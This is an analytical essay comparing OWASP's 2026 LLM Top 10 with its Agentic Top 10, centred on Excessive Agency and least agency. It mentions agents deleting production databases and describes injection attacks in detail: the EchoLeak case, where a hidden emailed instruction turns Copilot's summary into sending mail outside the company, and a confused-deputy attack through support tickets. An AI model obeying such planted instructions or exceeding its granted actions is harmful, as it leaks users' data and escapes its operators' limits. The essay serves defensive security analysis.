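Least agency goes beyond least privilege. Suppose two agents have the same right to delete records, and one deletes them every night while the other proposes a list and waits for approval. They are equal under least privilege because their access is the same, but the second is preferable under least agency. OWASP had listed excessive autonomy as a root cause of Excessive Agency since 2023, and that would also have favoured the agent that waits. The login company Auth0 nonetheless presents least agency as a shift for 2026, with autonomy as the new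 variable.

ThreatLocker describes least agency in practice as limiting what an agent can invoke, under what conditions, and which actions it can take without oversight. The Excessive Agency entry already covered most of this under functionality and autonomy. Hughes calls least agency "a new concept for many" and lists it beside least privilege among the mitigations for ASI02, so it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

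The question of whether a task needs an agent at all seems new. The earlier remedy for excessive autonomy was to have a person approve high-impact actions, which assumes that the model will choose them. Least agency can avoid giving the model that choice in the first place. If the organisation deletes records after seven years, a scheduled database job can do it without a model, and no hidden instruction can change which records count as old. A model could still write the summary.

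This question is useful at the design stage but hard to turn into a test. An auditor can compare the permissions on an account with the ones a program uses, but there is no similar inventory of autonomy, and a developer can nearly always say that letting the agent decide adds some value.

### EchoLeak under both lists

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a user's email and files. It became public in 2025 and has the identifier CVE-2025-32711, according to the security vendor Cycode. Sotiropoulos and colleagues used it as their example of goal hijack. Sotiropoulos's slides describe a variant in which an attacker emails someone a hidden instruction, and the person later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. The instruction changes Copilot's task from summarising the messages to sending earlier emails and attachments outside the company. He calls this a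 "zero-click" attack, which here can only mean that the victim doesn't have to click anything in the attacker's email, since they do ask for the summary.

Under the LLM Top 10, the variant involves at least two entries. The hidden instruction is an indirect prompt injection (LLM01), and the loss of the emails is sensitive information disclosure (LLM02). A third entry may apply, depending on how the data gets out. If Copilot sends it with a mail function it doesn't need, or without asking, the system also has excessive agency (LLM06). If the data escapes because another program displays Copilot's output without checking it, improper output handling (LLM05) fits better.

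The agentic list classifies the change of task as ASI01, regardless of how the data leaves. Under Galileo's reading of the boundary, ASI02 also applies if the hijacked agent then misuses a tool. Giving an incident both labels is normal in practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* allows several ASI codes per incident, and all 451 of its records that fall within the list's scope have at least one. The LLM labels are more useful for finding which part of the software to repair, while ASI01 better summarizes what happened to the agent.

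Permissions complicate the case for the older entry. Sotiropoulos notes that Copilot leaked the data using the victim's own permissions. OWASP itself recommends that a tool working for one person act under that person's identity. This still helps, because it keeps the attacker from data the victim can't open. But an assistant that summarises someone's mail has to be able to read it, and a senior employee's mail alone may be valuable to an attacker.

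Sotiropoulos concludes that restricting access still matters but "alone is not enough". He adds checks on content, monitoring of use and separation of duties. Separation of duties here could mean that the component that reads outside email cannot also send data out. His deployment guide is less cautious about the same product. It rates the risk complexity of embedded assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot as low, "limited to manipulation and data leaks", and does not include ASI02 among their priority entries, even though OWASP's taxonomy had used an office copilot to illustrate tool misuse.

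## 2026: Excessive Agency rises to third, and the case for and against two lists

In early August 2026, eight months after the Agentic Top 10 came out, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its older list, the LLM Top 10. Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. The table gives the new order, with the changes in scope taken mostly from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | Change besides rank |
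|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Adds instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and injections that persist in memory |
| LLM02 | LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Severity depends on what the recipient can learn |
| LLM03 | LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Refers readers to the Agentic Top 10 |
| LLM04 | LLM03 | Supply Chain | Adds misplaced trust in model artifacts |
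| LLM05 | LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Adds subverted fine-tuning |
| LLM06 | LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Focuses on cheap requests that are expensive to answer |
| LLM07 | LLM09 | Misinformation | Adds wrong output that triggers actions |
| LLM08 | LLM07 | Hidden Context Exposure | New name for System Prompt Leakage, with a wider scope |
| LLM09 | LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None |
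| LLM10 | LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Adds output shown in terminals and links that load automatically |

Cyber Security News printed a different order from the table, with Unbounded Consumption tenth, its place in 2025. But SC Media, which produced its article in partnership with the OWASP project, gives the same order as the table. So does *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide based on OWASP's own PDF.

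The new numbers can mislead anyone who uses older documents. LLM06 now means Unbounded Consumption, whereas in the threat taxonomy it means Excessive Agency.

### A vote checked against incidents

Earlier editions relied on the contributors' judgement. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that for this edition the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project's classifiers were able to categorize 6,639 of them. The other 1,075, about one in seven, had too little detail.

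The practitioners' vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and the incident record one quarter. The project leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because the list is a consensus product and they didn't want one noisy year of data to override it. They consider a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident record differ widely.

Excessive Agency did well in both the vote and the data. In OWASP's (2026) press release of 2 September, Michael Bargury called it the risk where expert judgement and the record "agree most clearly". Bargury co-founded Zenity, which supports the project and sells security for agents. Invicti had made the same point in August, but it also calls Sensitive Information Disclosure the one entry where vote and data fully agree. Citadelo, which sells penetration tests, says the same of that entry in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). None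 of the three sources gives Excessive Agency's rank on each measure. It finished third overall, so if the two measures do agree on it, it was probably near third on both.

Practitioners, by contrast, voted prompt injection first, though on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a "defense effect". Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top on incidents, and it rose two places.

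The weights alone don't explain how prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had averaged the ranks using these weights, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (three quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). Sensitive Information Disclosure would have scored 2 and taken first place if it came second on both measures. OWASP may have combined vote totals instead of ranks, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a poor incident score.

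### What the incident counts can show

The incident record is decent evidence that overpowered systems cause damage in practice, which was mostly a prediction in 2023. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous a typical agent is, because nobody knows how many agents were running. If companies deployed five times as many agents in a year, incidents could rise even as each agent became safer.

The choice of databases also matters, because a vulnerability database mostly lists flaws in products that many customers use. When a company gives its own agent an overly powerful database account, there is usually no product flaw to report, so these databases may undercount Excessive Agency. New European reporting rules probably won't fill this gap. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that since 11 September the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers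 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but that it governs products, not how customers deploy agents.

Incidents can also be hard to classify. The mailbox attack, for example, is both a prompt injection and a case of excessive agency. If a classifier has to pick one category, its choice raises one risk's count at the expense of the other's. The forwarded mail is also easier to notice than the injected sentence that caused it, which could keep prompt injection's count low regardless of how well teams defend against it.

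OWASP's explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection or victims rarely recognised it. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. That alone should produce more incidents. Both statements can be true if most of the successful defence happens outside the model, where a developer can limit the damage from an injection that works.

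The 2026 edition's main advice to developers is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to design everything around it so that this does no serious harm. Wilson said that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that careful programming largely prevents. But OWASP's 2023 release candidate had already found no fully reliable way to prevent prompt injection inside the model.

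### What changed in the Excessive Agency entry

The LLM Top 10 grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo, but Excessive Agency changed little. Infosecurity Magazine gives the same definition and three root causes as the 2025 entry, and Citadelo found the mitigations much the same. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, finds no special additions to the entry and concludes that a long-anticipated risk has now appeared in the real world.

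The clearest addition is a reference to the Agentic Top 10 for cases where the model is an actor and not just a component. An appendix maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, replacing the links that each entry had in 2025. Three of the nine are OWASP's own, including the Agentic Top 10.

OWASP also drew a diagram, which Eric describes, of how the risks combine. It has three rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and the resulting harm in the centre. Excessive Agency is in the middle ring because it can make a successful injection cause a dangerous action instead of just a wrong answer. A dashed border marks it as a possible way in as well, since a compromised tool can start an attack. In the mailbox attack, the injection is the way in, and the unneeded send function is the amplifier that makes theft possible.

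The Prompt Injection entry gained more new text about agents than the Excessive Agency entry did. NTTデータ先端技術 quotes an attack in which someone with few privileges puts instructions in a support ticket, feedback form or issue tracker. A more privileged user's model reads them and uses that user's privileges to, for example, copy code repositories or dump a database. This is a confused deputy attack, which the agentic list puts under ASI03.

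### An objection to restricting agency

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to the remedy. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs enough agency to repair itself, and that restricting an AI system makes it worse at finding and closing its own security gaps. In his words, the cure is "more agency — pointed at the right thing". He accepts in principle the advice to contain damage, but expects security teams to respond with more gates and approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new at every run. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly, tracing their cause and letting the system adapt.

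This is a fair criticism of human approval, which slows an agent down and depends on a reviewer's attention. It is weaker against limits on permissions, because they don't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. A database account without permission to delete records can't delete them, whatever the model outputs. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, argues in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not.

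Feedback also comes too late to prevent some failures, such as an agent deleting a production database, even if the agent learns from the mistake. In the entry, OWASP objects only to agency beyond what the task needs, so least privilege would still give an agent access to the software it has to repair. Maccherone's objection applies equally to least agency in the agentic list, so it doesn't help settle whether OWASP needed two lists.

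### The case for a separate list

The leaders of the agentic work said that the LLM Top 10 had covered excessive agency but that the project had to "go deeper". Wilson described agents as bringing a different class of threats, but kept the LLM list as a core resource. OWASP's December 2025 announcement similarly refers to the "unique risks posed by autonomous AI agents". Wilson founded the LLM project and is also chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, so he has an interest in both the guidance and the market for it.

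Utter (2026), in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, argues that the LLM list secures the model layer and the agentic list secures the execution layer. Utter writes for A10 Networks, which sells AI security products. The distinction is easy to remember, but it wrongly puts Excessive Agency in the model layer. The entry's three causes are in the tools, the accounts and the missing approvals, which all belong to the execution layer.

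OWASP itself distinguishes between a model that is a component of an application and a model that acts. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, also from a security vendor, turns this distinction into three questions about each AI component: whether it can call tools or other systems, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to and what depends on that. The answers are meant to tell a team which list to use.

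The questions are sensible, but if the first were enough to move a system to the agentic list, the LLM list would lose its third entry, Excessive Agency. A model with no tools can't have excessive functionality, and even the mailbox assistant, a simple summariser, calls a tool to fetch mail. OWASP doesn't keep strictly to the division between the lists either, since it includes "emerging Agentic AI systems" in its description of the LLM project. The division is therefore more useful for deciding when to read the second list than for sorting risks between the two.

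The better argument for a separate list is that the LLM list has too little room for agentic risks. Excessive Agency hardly changed in an edition that almost tripled in length. If NTTデータ先端技術 is right that the entry received no special additions, it still has no specific control for a compromised peer agent, a gap OWASP left in 2025. The agentic list covers false identities between agents under ASI07 and leaked credentials under ASI03. OWASP could have added these risks to the LLM list, but with only ten places it would have had to drop other entries or merge them into very broad ones. Developers whose chatbots have no tools would also have had to read past the added risks.

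### The case against

Hardly anyone has argued publicly against having two lists, so most of the objections have to come from OWASP's own documents. Patrick Farry came closest in 2025, when he argued that most of the original agentic threats also exist in other LLM systems. The taxonomy's references to LLM entries partly support his claim.

The 2026 edition has made the overlap larger. Besides the new material on prompt injection, Invicti describes changes to three other entries:

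- **Misinformation** now covers wrong output that drives tool calls, authorises actions or misleads other agents. This is close to ASI08, in which one agent's error spreads to others.
- **Unbounded Consumption** now asks for circuit breakers at the level of the agent. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security gives the reason in ReversingLabs: one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and a failed step may repeat many times.
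- **Hidden Context Exposure** covers descriptions of tools, retrieved policy text and anything else in the model's input that the user can't see. For an agent, that would include stored memories and the results of earlier tool calls.

The remedies overlap too. Constantin summarises a column in which Wilson argues that the hardest problems are now outside the model. Wilson recommends read-only tools in place of general connectors, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. All four were already among the 2025 controls for Excessive Agency. A team that had properly applied these controls to a single agent would find little new in Wilson's column, but would still need the agentic list's advice on memory.

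Overlap does little harm if the advice is consistent, and so far it mostly is. But it makes extra work for people who have to read both lists and decide which label to use.

### Incidents with two labels

OWASP's quarterly round-ups of real exploits can help test whether the lists separate cases. The round-up for the first quarter of 2026 has eight incidents, each with labels from both lists. One is a breach of the Mexican government, which Claw Times reports under LLM06, LLM02 and ASI02. The LLM numbers come from the 2025 edition, so LLM06 is Excessive Agency.

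In this case the agentic label adds little, since ASI02 took over most of Excessive Agency's coverage of tools. The LLM labels are more informative because LLM02 indicates that sensitive information leaked, and the agentic list has no entry for that.

Later round-ups follow the same practice. OWASP says the third-quarter round-up aligns each incident with the 2026 editions of both lists. The second-quarter round-up has six cases, which OWASP's *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* describes as involving AI integrations, coding tools and browser agents. In most of these systems, a model reads outside content and can act on it, so it isn't surprising that both lists apply.

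The round-ups therefore support the view that the two lists describe the same incidents in different ways. They can't show whether the agentic list is redundant, because OWASP selects the cases and gives each one both kinds of label. A better test would use incidents that fit one list badly, such as one agent impersonating another. ASI07 describes that directly, while the closest LLM entries concern poisoned data. If such incidents turn out to be common, the separate list will have been useful even to teams that know the older one well.

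### More lists and a crosswalk between them

The two top tens are no longer the only lists. OWASP also has a 21-entry guide to data security risks in generative AI, and Mend.io writes about an OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10. OWASP's *Resources Library* also has a guide to building secure MCP servers.

To help organisations use this guidance, OWASP maintains a crosswalk, a set of tables linking its risks to the controls in other frameworks. In April, an earlier version, the *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, linked 41 risks from the two top tens and the data security list to 17 frameworks. By September, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) linked 51 risks from four lists to 25 frameworks, including NIST's and the EU AI Act.

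The crosswalk saves a compliance team work, because the team can look up a control it already has and see which OWASP risks that control addresses. There are still 51 risks, though, and several must describe much the same thing, since they include Excessive Agency, ASI02 and ASI03.

OWASP has added to its agentic guidance, but as of 2 December 2026 its library still has only the first edition of the Agentic Top 10. In September OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification for enforcing limits on agents while they run, and it has since published a second version of its guide to securing agentic applications. The Agentic Top 10 is eight months older than the current LLM list, so its references to LLM entries use the old numbering.
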